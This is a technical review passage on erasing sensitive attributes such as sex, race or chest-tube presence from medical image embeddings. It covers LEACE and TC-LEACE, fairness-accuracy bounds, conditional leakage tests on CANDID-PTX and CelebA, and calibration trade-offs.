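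This doesn't rule out a benefit from complete erasure, because LEACE left a lot of nonlinear information behind and the 72 correlations also used linear probes. However, there is little reason to expect that hiding sex or age would stop a classifier from memorising individual X-rays.

The fairness estimates come from three runs per model. Each run split the same 15,000 patients differently, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary with other patients. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE to the test patients, which a clinic couldn't do for patients it hadn't seen yet, so the benefit might be smaller in practice. They tested erasure on only one dataset and only on small classifiers added to frozen models, so the results may not carry over to networks that developers train in full. RAD-DINO's original training data also included CheXpert.

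### What a leakage report should contain

Researchers who report that they have erased an attribute should give readers enough detail to judge which attempts at recovery they have ruled out:

- **The data.** They should use different patients to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them. Images of the same patient must stay in the same set.
- **The probes.** They should train new probes after erasure, including a linear one, a neural network and at least one other kind. Akbari and colleagues warn that some nonlinear erasers protect an attribute against only one class of probe. An automated search is better still.
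- **The unit.** They should test single images and, if an attacker could have several per patient, patient averages too.
- **The comparison scores.** They should report the probe's score before erasure, the score for guessing, and the score for predicting A from Y alone. For two groups and a yes-or-no diagnosis, the last is an AUROC of (1 + |β|)/2, where β is the difference in prevalence. For fluid around the lungs in White and Black CheXpert patients, this is 0.54. A probe that scores lower may still reveal race among patients with the same diagnosis, so that needs its own test.
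- **The attacker's access.** They should state whether an attacker has only the erased embeddings or also the diagnoses, the original images or the network's weights. If the weights are available, they should test further training from several layers.
- **The other outcomes.** They should report task performance at the same erasure setting, with the variation between runs. If they say that erasure improves fairness or hides who was in the training data, they should measure errors by group or run a membership attack.

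## The smallest possible accuracy cost of removal

Even with a perfect erasure method, a model would make mistakes if illness were more common in one group than in another. Marginal invariance makes the model flag the same share of each group as ill, so the difference in prevalence sets a minimum number of mistakes.

### The prevalence bound

Suppose that 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 are ill, and that the model flags 20% of each. In every 100 people from group 1, it misses at least 10 of the 30 who are ill. In every 100 from group 0, at least 10 of the 20 it flags are healthy. In general, if the model flags a share r of everyone, a group's error rate e is at least the distance between r and that group's prevalence π, so

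e₁ + e₀ ≥ |r − π₁| + |r − π₀| ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

The second step holds because moving r towards one prevalence moves it away from the other, or leaves it outside both.

| Share flagged in both groups | Minimum error in group 1 | Minimum error in group 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |

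Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound for every classifier that meets demographic parity in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. At least one group therefore has an error rate no lower than half the prevalence difference, which is 10% here.

The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split between the groups, and a developer who minimises the overall error rate may put all of them on the smaller group. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the patients, the overall error rate is lowest when the model flags 10% of each group. That rate can be as low as 2%, but the model then misses 20 of every 30 ill people in group 1.

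Reaching the minimum of 20 points also requires the encoder to treat the groups differently. When r is 30%, for example, it has to make some healthy people in group 0 look ill, but none in group 1. If the model flagged the same share of ill people and the same share of healthy people in both groups, it could meet demographic parity only by flagging ill and healthy people at the same rate. The most accurate such model flags nobody, and its errors sum to 40 points.

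Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, turned this conflict into a limit on how informative any representation can be. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the difference between the groups' positive rates and ρ the larger of the differences in their true positive and false positive rates. In each group,

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₁ − π₀|

Suppose a model flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in one group, a difference of 0.6. If prevalence is 30% in one group and 10% in the other, ε + ρ must be at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Under exact demographic parity ε is zero, so the groups' true or false positive rates must differ by at least 12 percentage points.

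Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair encoder on two income datasets and one reoffending dataset. All stayed within the limit, and most kept much less information than it allows. A rule with separate, partly random thresholds for each group came close to the limit over part of the range, so the encoders seem to have lost more information than necessary. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) extends this kind of analysis to regression, where the model predicts a number.

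### What the bound leaves open

The bound weakens quickly when erasure is incomplete. Zhao and Gordon show that the errors sum to at least |π₁ − π₀| − D, where D is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. If the groups are equal in size and the best possible probe for A is right 55% of the time, D is 0.1 and the minimum in the example falls from 20 points to 10. If the probe is right 60% of the time, D is 0.2 and the minimum is zero.

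The bound is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy a mediocre classifier loses. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They then used an adversary to hide gender and gave the adversary increasing weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Difference in positive rate |
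|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

Exact parity would require the two error rates to sum to at least 19.7 points. They already summed to 27.5 without an adversary, so the bound didn't require an increase. Removing most of the difference in positive rate added only two points to the sum. The heaviest weight then added 6.5 more and hardly changed the difference, so that extra error came from the training method.

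In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), McNamara, Ong and Williamson also found small losses on this census data and on data about reoffending. They suggest the models could instead use features that predict the outcome but are unrelated to the attribute. Such features can't bring a classifier's error below the bound, but they can keep its accuracy close to the original if its error was already well above the bound.

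McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, considers a setup in which one organisation cleans the data without knowing what another will predict from it. McNamara calls the resulting loss the cost of mistrust. It is the difference between the best balance of accuracy and fairness achievable with the cleaned data and the best achievable with the original. It can't be negative, because anyone with the original data could clean it themselves. It is zero if the cleaning only merges people who would have received the same decision anyway.

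Erasure can harm ranking less than it harms yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a perfect model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and the developer replaces each patient's score with their percentile within their own group. The new score has the same distribution in both groups, so it carries no information about A, and the ranking within each group is still perfect. The only ranking mistakes are between ill patients in group 1, who make up the top 30% of their group, and healthy patients in group 0, some of whom are in the top 30% of theirs. With groups of equal size, the overall AUROC falls from 1 to 0.97. But at any single threshold on the new score, the two groups' error rates still sum to at least 20 percentage points.

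In experiments, the effect on ranking has varied widely. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used fair normalizing flows to hide sex in the CheXpert chest X-rays, after removing half of the women with the condition being predicted to widen the prevalence gap. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.83 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.85 to 0.84 for an enlarged heart, while the difference in positive rate between the sexes shrank from 15 and 13 points, respectively, to one point. On five tabular datasets, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.19. Less complete erasure may explain part of the smaller drop on the X-rays, where the best probe for the hidden attribute still reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data.

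### Why erasure can't help on familiar data

Groups differ in more than prevalence. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues make an argument that also covers differences in how a disease looks and how people label it, though it doesn't give the size of the loss. The argument uses their causal scheme, in which data are unbiased if the features the attribute causes (X_A) provide no information about Y beyond that in the features the disease causes (X_Z).

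Jones and colleagues call erasure effective if it removes information about A that ordinary training would have encoded. In the training data,

I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_erased) = 0

They call it harmless if the erased representation keeps everything the image reveals about the diagnosis. In the test data,

I(Y; R_erased) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)

They assume that ordinary training produces a representation that depends on the features needed to predict Y and on no others. Their proof then runs as follows:

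1. An erased representation can depend only on X_Z, because X_A reveals A.
2. An ordinary representation is independent of A exactly when the training data are unbiased, since only then can the model ignore X_A.
3. If erasure is effective, the ordinary representation must have encoded A, so the training data are biased.
4. If erasure is harmless, X_A must add nothing to X_Z, so the test data are unbiased.
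5. Erasure therefore can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution.

The first step is not always true. The percentile score above depends on the patient's group, which the encoder would have to infer from X_A, but the score contains no information about that group.

There is still another way to reach the conclusion. If an erased representation keeps all the information about Y, it determines each patient's exact risk, P(Y | X). That risk must be independent of A, because everything computed from the erased representation is. An ordinary model that keeps only what it needs to compute the risk would then not encode A either, so there would be nothing to erase.

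This argument still depends on the assumption that ordinary training ignores irrelevant features, and real networks don't behave that way. Parikh and colleagues found that all their ordinary models encoded more about the attribute than accurate prediction required. In the X-ray models, the flows reduced the best probe's score for sex from 0.98 to 0.62 or 0.64 and lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.01.

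Developers can therefore erase some information with almost no loss of accuracy. But if a model wasn't using that information, erasing it won't change its diagnoses much. Erasure also can't raise the best accuracy achievable on data like the training data, because R can't contain more information about Y than X does.

Jones and colleagues accept that erasure might help a model with too little data or training by stopping it from learning chance patterns. They doubt this matters for large networks trained on large datasets. But many medical datasets are small, so the exception may matter more in medicine than elsewhere.

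### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues tested these ideas on two chest X-ray datasets, two of skin images and one of photographs of the back of the eye. Pairing each dataset with the attributes it records gave eleven combinations. For each, they made three distorted copies of the training data, always changing half of the ill patients in one group:

- To change how the disease looks, they made those patients' images less sharp.
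- To change prevalence, they deleted those patients.
- To change the labelling, they marked those patients as healthy.

On the original data and on each copy, they trained an ordinary network, one with an adversary that hides A, and one with a class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). They repeated each training run five times, for a total of 660 runs. They tested every network on undistorted images, which they treated as unbiased.

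When the training data were also undistorted, erasure either lowered each group's accuracy or barely changed it in every combination. This fits earlier benchmarks, which found no consistent gain over ordinary training.

When the researchers distorted the training data, erasure helped mainly if they had blurred images, and the gain went to the group whose images were blurred. It helped little if they had deleted or relabelled patients.

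The prevalence bound may explain these trends. If 40% of each group is ill, deleting half of the ill patients in one group lowers its recorded prevalence to 25%, and relabelling half lowers it to 20%. Because the groups' recorded prevalences now differ, an encoder that hides A has to make errors on the training data. Blurring leaves both prevalences at 40%, so hiding A needn't conflict with the labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the class-conditional method showed the same trends even though it allows positive rates to differ between groups.

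The results also depended on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell a patient's group from an image. Jones and Glocker measure it by the AUROC of a classifier trained to predict the group. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The gains from erasure occurred at the high end of this range, while at the low end erasure made diagnoses substantially less accurate for both groups.

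The gains are easier to explain. Jones and Glocker write the risk that a model learns as

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A = a) · P(A = a | X)

where the sum runs over the groups. If the image clearly shows the group, P(A = a | X) is close to 1 for one group and 0 for the rest, so the model can learn a separate, bad rule for the group with distorted data. Erasure can help by making it share the good rule. If the image hardly shows the group, everyone gets nearly the same blend of rules, and there is little for erasure to correct.

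That explains why erasure doesn't help when A is hard to read. To explain why it does harm, Jones and colleagues suggest that the features that reveal A are then more tightly entangled with those that reveal the disease. A chest X-ray may show sex through many features unrelated to the disease, and a network can drop those. In an eye photograph, the few weak clues to sex may lie in the same blood vessels and tissue that the network needs for diagnosis.

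The training method could also be responsible for the accuracy loss. The adversary had the same weight in all eleven combinations. When an image contains almost no information about A, an adversary may learn chance patterns in the training set, and the encoder may destroy useful features to hide those patterns. A lower weight might have prevented some of the accuracy loss.

It is also unclear whether separability itself causes the pattern. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or eye images. The datasets differ in other ways that could affect how well a network performs when trained against an adversary. A better test would vary how easily a model can detect A within one dataset, for example by adding a visible mark to some of the images.

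### When removal can raise accuracy

Removing a model's use of A can raise accuracy if A predicts Y in the training data but not where the model will be used. Take the same two groups, with prevalences of 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 0 in the training data, and suppose the image gives a signal that is right for 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones. A patient with a positive signal has a 71% chance of being ill in group 1 but only a 39% chance in group 0, so the most accurate model flags patients with a positive signal in group 1 and nobody in group 0. If the groups are equal in size, their average prevalence is 20%, and the most accurate model that can't tell them apart flags every patient with a positive signal.

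Now suppose that the 10% figure came from poor access to care, and that the model will work where both prevalences are 20%.

| Error rate | Group 1, prevalences as in training | Group 0, prevalences as in training | Group 1, both 20% | Group 0, both 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the group | 15% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Model that ignores the group | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Ignoring the group lowers accuracy for group 0 by five points if nothing changes and raises it by five points if prevalence changes. Accuracy understates the human benefit of that gain, because the model that uses the group misses every ill patient in group 0.

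Full erasure goes further than ignoring the group, and it may lose this gain. In the training data, 36% of group 1 and 22% of group 0 have a positive signal, so the signal reveals something about A. Erasure has to remove that information too, which distorts the only evidence of disease the model has. A developer who wants the model to stop relying on X_A may therefore do better to correct the training data than to make R independent of A, for example by reweighting patients so that prevalence is equal in both groups.

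Wrong labels in one group can also make removal worthwhile, because a model that recognises the group can learn to repeat the errors. In the 660 runs, though, erasure brought little benefit even when the researchers had introduced the wrong labels themselves.

It is harder to show that removal has raised accuracy in a real clinic, because that requires test data without the bias. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer who had such data could train on it and wouldn't need to remove the attribute.

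## Erasing an attribute within each diagnosis

Marginal invariance reduces accuracy because it removes even the information about a patient's group that a correct diagnosis reveals. Class-conditional invariance instead lets the representation R reveal whatever the diagnosis Y reveals about the attribute A, and erases only the rest.

He and colleagues work out a linear version of this target for hospitals that share embeddings instead of images. Each hospital wants its embeddings to let recipients predict one diagnosis but reveal no more about a sensitive attribute than that diagnosis does.

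### What a diagnosis gives away

Imputation means guessing the attribute A from the diagnosis Y alone. Its best AUROC is (1 + |β|)/2, where β is the difference in prevalence between the groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, this is 0.6. He et al. call this best AUROC the imputation ceiling, and any further information about A in R is conditional leakage. To measure the leakage, they give an attacker both R and the true diagnosis, then compute the AUROC for A only over pairs of patients who share a diagnosis. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the attacker found no leakage.

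If R has no conditional leakage, no attacker can beat the ceiling, but a score below the ceiling doesn't prove that there is none.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) draws this distinction for attacks on trained models. It uses "imputation" more broadly, to mean guessing an attribute from everything else the attacker knows about a person. One test was to pick out Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records to learn from, 62 of the top 100 candidates from imputation were Hispanic, compared with 64 from an attack with full access to the model. With only 50 similar records, the figures were 24 and 50. A model can therefore help an attacker who doesn't know the population, even if it reveals little to one who does. This matters less with a single diagnosis, since the attacker only needs to know which group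 has the disease more often.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what the label itself reveals. People who use a service agree to reveal the answer it computes, so they can't hide what others can infer from that answer. These inferences can still surprise them. For example, in a collection of face photographs, the label "Attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "Male", so a service that rates attractiveness also gets some information about gender.

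Stadler and colleagues also prove that if any image could receive any label, no useful representation can keep to this limit for every possible attribute at once. To do so, R would have to reveal nothing about an image beyond its label, so it would have one distribution for all images labelled ill and one for all images labelled healthy. But the network computes R from the image alone, so R's distribution for a given image can't depend on which label doctors give it. Since any image could receive either label, the two distributions must be the same, which makes R useless. The proof fails if the image fully determines the label, because the network can then output just the label.

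More generally, if R makes a classifier 1.5 times as accurate as guessing, there is some attribute that an attacker who already knows Y can predict at least about 1.5 times as accurately with R as without it. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on 12 face-labelling tasks to look for such attributes. In every task, at least one other attribute leaked more than the network had gained on the task. When they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, they could always find another that leaked more than the network's gain. Conditional erasure is therefore realistic only for attributes that the developer has named in advance, and He and colleagues name one at a time.

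### Why the two targets conflict

When A and Y are associated, R can't be linearly guarded both over all patients and within each diagnosis, unless it loses its linear signal for the diagnosis. The proof needs only averages:

1. Take any linear score computed from R. Let g₁ be its average among ill patients and g₀ its average among healthy ones.
2. If R is linearly guarded within each diagnosis, these averages are the same in both groups.
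3. A group with prevalence π then has an overall average of g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀).
4. The two groups' overall averages therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀).
5. Linear guardedness over all patients requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates ill from healthy patients on average.

The same argument holds for the average of any function of the score, so nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If R is independent of A but is still informative about Y, it must have conditional leakage. SPLINCE can't avoid the conflict either, because it preserves the covariance between R and Y, and therefore the difference between g₁ and g₀.

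Even when A and Y are unrelated, hiding A overall doesn't always hide it within each diagnosis. Suppose A and Y are independent fair coin tosses, and R is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Nobody can learn anything about A from R alone, but anyone who also knows Y can work out A exactly.

### TC-LEACE

The groups' average representations can differ for two reasons. Patients with the same diagnosis may look different in the two groups, and one group may have more ill patients, whose images look different because they are ill. LEACE removes the sum of the two. He and colleagues' method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes only the first:

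r(R) = R − W⁺P_C W(R − E[R])

As in LEACE, W whitens the data and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Only the projection differs. P_C projects onto the directions Wc₁ and Wc₀, where c₁ is the covariance between R and A among ill patients and c₀ is that covariance among healthy patients. TC-LEACE may have to remove both directions, because an attribute such as sex can show up differently in ill and healthy patients. LEACE removes only one direction, so it can leave a linear trace of the attribute within a diagnosis even when β is zero.

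The developer needs both labels to fit TC-LEACE, but can then apply the same edit to every new patient without knowing either. Among edits that multiply R by a matrix and add a constant, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change that equalises the groups' averages within each diagnosis.

Earlier methods used parts of this idea. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues used single-label probes with INLP. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear eraser only on cases with a positive label, which leaves the negative cases unconstrained.

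In the earlier example with two coordinates, x1 is Y plus noise and x2 is A plus noise, and prevalence is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the groups have the same average on x1 and differ by 1 on x2. TC-LEACE therefore leaves x1 exactly as it was and replaces x2 with a scaled copy of x1. With the noise at 0.5, a linear score can reach the following AUROCs:

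| What remains | Illness | A, among all patients | A, among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates (no erasure) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| x1 − 0.6·x2 (LEACE) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| x1 (TC-LEACE) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

LEACE makes A almost unreadable overall but leaves it quite readable to anyone who knows the diagnosis. TC-LEACE makes A almost unreadable within each diagnosis, while overall readability stays at 0.75. This remaining readability comes entirely from the diagnosis and is below the imputation ceiling of 0.80.

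### Collapsed lungs and chest tubes

He and colleagues tested this on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task is to recognise pneumothorax, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, which is clearly visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

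| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. β is therefore 0.77, and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

The researchers mainly used embeddings from RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray model that Askari and Golnari also tested. They used separate patients for fitting the erasers, training the attackers and testing. Each attacker was a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation.

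| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE preserved about three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier lost with LEACE, and conditional leakage was about the same. Most of LEACE's erasure therefore hid only information about the attribute that the diagnosis already reveals. But the neural network lost just 0.021 with LEACE, so a recipient who can train one would gain little from TC-LEACE.

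Erasure reduced the linear classifier's performance mostly on treated patients. Before erasure, the classifier scored 0.949 at separating treated pneumothoraces from X-rays with neither finding, and 0.886 for untreated ones. LEACE lowered these figures to 0.614 and 0.808, so the treated cases became harder to recognise than the untreated ones. Making a score's average equal across groups causes this shift when one group has far more of the disease. With TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.887 and 0.854. TC-LEACE therefore also did better than LEACE on the untreated cases, which a clinic would care about most, so its advantage doesn't come only from keeping tubes as a shortcut.

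TC-LEACE also seems to have weakened that shortcut. The original linear classifier's pneumothorax score separated patients with tubes from those without at 0.909, better than the true diagnosis does, which suggests the classifier was partly detecting tubes. After TC-LEACE, this fell to 0.835, below the true diagnosis's level.

He and colleagues repeated the test with BiomedCLIP and with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss. Its conditional AUROC was 0.023 to 0.025 higher than LEACE's, a small but detectable increase. The researchers had decided to treat any rise below 0.0785 as noise, a generous allowance. With only neural-network attackers, the difference shrank to 0.010 or less and was no longer clear.

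### Why the usual audits miss the leak

Developers commonly check an erased representation in two ways, and the LEACE embeddings passed both. The first check is whether a linear probe for A scores 0.5. It always does on the data used to fit LEACE, no matter how much information about A remains within each diagnosis.

The second check compares an attacker who has only R with someone who knows only the label. The attacker reached 0.804 for tubes, below the label-only ceiling of 0.886, even though the embeddings still added information to the diagnosis and the attacker could reach 0.771 within each diagnosis. The overall score masked this because it is based on pairs of one patient with a tube and one without, and only about 20% of those pairs share a diagnosis. The other 80% mostly measure how well the attacker can tell pneumothorax from its absence, and this part of the score fell because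 LEACE had made that harder.

TC-LEACE would also pass the second check, at 0.857, but it would fail the first because it is designed to keep the link between tubes and pneumothorax. Its overall AUROC would make it look leakier than LEACE, even though the two leak about equally within each diagnosis.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) used an earlier version of this comparison with the label to measure bias, and found that the correct labels alone predicted the gender of a person in a photograph about 68% of the time in two datasets. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, use it to show that their method protects privacy. They train a network to send images over a noisy channel, and refit a separate LEACE projection for each label during training. With smiling as the task and "Male" as the attribute,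 their attacker was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% when guessing from only whether the person is smiling. They conclude that the representation reveals no more than the task prediction does.

That doesn't follow, since the attacker could still do better among people who are all smiling. A network with no privacy protection also passed the check, and the attacker scored 56.9% against it. When Eid and colleagues turned off every privacy term in their system, the attacker's accuracy stayed at 55.3%.

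### Why orthogonalization made the leak worse

He and colleagues also tried the orthogonalization method that Weber and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays. It raised the neural-network attacker's AUROC for tubes among patients with the same diagnosis:

| Embeddings | No erasure | Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

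Orthogonalization uses each patient's true attribute to decide what to subtract. With a single yes-or-no attribute, it shifts every patient with a tube by the same amount relative to every patient without one. The size and direction of the shift come from the average difference between the two groups, much of which arises because patients with tubes usually have a pneumothorax. The edit therefore removes much of the evidence of pneumothorax from patients with tubes, but not from patients who have the same diagnosis and no tube. If two patients had identical embeddings and only one had a tube, their embeddings would differ after the edit, and an attacker can learn to infer the attribute from that difference.

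The researchers added this exploratory test after the main experiment, but the increase was large with all three models. With a weakly associated attribute, the part of the shift that comes from the diagnosis would be smaller. Weber and colleagues couldn't have seen the problem in their own results, because they measured how well a probe could predict the attributes over all patients.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

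A single pair of labels isn't enough to show how the results depend on β, so He and colleagues returned to CelebA's celebrity photographs, where they could use one attribute as the task and another as the sensitive attribute. They fixed 100 pairs in advance, and 85 had enough images for every combination of the two attributes. The strength of the association between them ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones.

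Most of the conditional leakage remained after LEACE in all four image models. The attackers' average AUROC among people with the same task label was still 0.860 to 0.900, which preserved 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC by only another 0.004 to 0.009. Both methods remove linear traces of the attribute, but the neural-network attackers relied mostly on other information.

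The experiment also supported a formula for predicting the cost of LEACE before applying it. Suppose that a linear classifier separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of a. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, LEACE changes the AUROC for ill patients in the high-prevalence group and healthy patients in the other to

Φ((1 − β)·Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the reverse pairs, 1 + β replaces 1 − β, so their AUROC rises. If a is 0.90 and β is 0.77, the first figure falls to 0.62. A general version of this formula, using only measurements made before erasure, predicted the average loss from pairs in different groups to within about 0.003. On the chest X-rays it overestimated that loss, at 0.146 instead of 0.128, because the groups' averages weren't exactly equal in new patients.

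One of the researchers' main hypotheses failed. They had predicted that, averaged over all the pairs, TC-LEACE would cause a smaller loss than LEACE when comparing people from different groups. The loss was smaller, at 0.004 to 0.007 with TC-LEACE and 0.011 to 0.014 with LEACE. But after correction for the experiment's twelve tests, the p-values were 0.056 to 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold they had set.

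TC-LEACE helped mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference. In the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the breakdown by thirds was descriptive and not one of the planned tests.

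### From chest tubes to race and sex

A chest tube is a visible object that doctors insert because of the diagnosis, so its association with the diagnosis is unusually strong. Race and sex are usually much less informative. For fluid around the lungs in White and Black CheXpert patients, β is 0.08. If a is 0.90, the formula gives 0.88 for ill White patients and healthy Black patients, and 0.92 for healthy White patients and ill Black patients. TC-LEACE had almost no benefit for face attributes with associations of about that size. It would probably save little accuracy for race in CheXpert, though it could matter more for age, or for a disease that is far more common in one sex. He and colleagues didn't test any demographic attribute on medical images.

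TC-LEACE would also be hard to fit for a small group with few cases of a disease. In the chest X-ray test, it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. Among patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker scored higher after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). When the researchers fitted both erasers on the embeddings to be released, the attacker's score fell to 0.502 with TC-LEACE but only to 0.564 with LEACE. A hospital could do the same when releasing a fixed dataset, but not when editing new patients' embeddings as they arrive. The measured leakage is also uncertain, because there were too few X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax to choose between attackers by their performance within each diagnosis.

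The method also depends on accurate diagnoses. If doctors have missed more disease in one group, TC-LEACE will preserve the false link between that group and good health, because it keeps whatever the recorded diagnosis reveals about group membership.

Neither eraser stops nonlinear attackers, and He and colleagues don't offer a nonlinear version. Developers who can train the whole network have other options. In *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), Pogodin and Deka use a regression to predict features of A from Y, then penalise any dependence between R and what the regression couldn't predict. With rich enough features, the penalty is zero only if R is independent of A given Y. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) instead penalises I(R; A | Y), the information R adds about A once Y is known, and weighs it against I(R; Y), the information useful for the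 task. A hospital with finished embeddings can't use these training methods, so He and colleagues suggest access restrictions and data use agreements where nonlinear attacks are a concern.

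## Effects on error rates and calibration across groups

Whether removing a sensitive attribute makes a model fairer depends on the type of removal and the definition of fairness. Parikh and colleagues show that marginal and class-conditional invariance each guarantee one common fairness criterion but conflict with others when prevalence differs between groups. They conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

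### What each kind of invariance guarantees

Under marginal invariance, the representation R has the same distribution in every group. The risk scores are computed from R, so they do too, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires the distributions to match only among people with the same label, which implies equalized odds.

A useful model can't meet both criteria when prevalence differs. If its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the shares it flags differ by

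β × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

where β is the difference in prevalence. Marginal invariance forces this difference to zero, so it has to give the groups different error rates. The prevalence bound comes from the same conflict.

Both kinds of invariance also conflict with calibration by group. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill. Under marginal invariance, the two groups have the same average predicted risk. If that average is 20%, it is ten percentage points too low for the first group and ten too high for the second. Under class-conditional invariance, a score that is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones multiplies the odds of illness by four in both groups. Those odds start at 3 to 7 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so patients with that score have a 63% chance of being ill in the first group and a 31% chance in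 the second. No single predicted risk is right for both. Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem only if the model separates ill from healthy patients perfectly.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide how ill a patient is. It requires R to have the same distribution among ill patients in both groups. If doctors usually find the disease at a more advanced stage in one group, the encoder has to give some severe cases in that group the same representation as milder cases in the other. A hospital that uses the scores to decide whom to see first would then lose information it needs.

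Class-conditional invariance can survive a change in prevalence, for example when doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that recognise a disease better in women, as long as ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. Marginal invariance depends on the mix of ill and healthy patients, so it breaks when that mix changes in one group. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data where the groups had equal prevalences and tested them on data where the prevalences differed. The difference in positive rate between groups rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance, while the gap in error rates stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 with class-conditional invariance.

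### Tests on census records

Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows to test both kinds of removal on five tabular datasets. The clearest case is a Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation and the sensitive attribute is sex. To widen the difference in prevalence between the sexes, they deleted the records of half the women with such occupations, which left 20% of women and 62% of men with the positive label.

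In the table, the parity gap is the difference in positive rate between groups, and the equalized-odds gap is the difference in their true and false positive rates. The calibration gap is the difference in how far each group's average prediction misses its actual rate.

| Dutch census | Ordinary training | Marginal removal | Class-conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
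| AUROC of the best probe for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Calibration gap | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Marginal removal achieved parity but worsened almost every other measure. The model's average prediction was about 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. Class-conditional removal left the model nearly as accurate as before and made its error rates slightly more equal.

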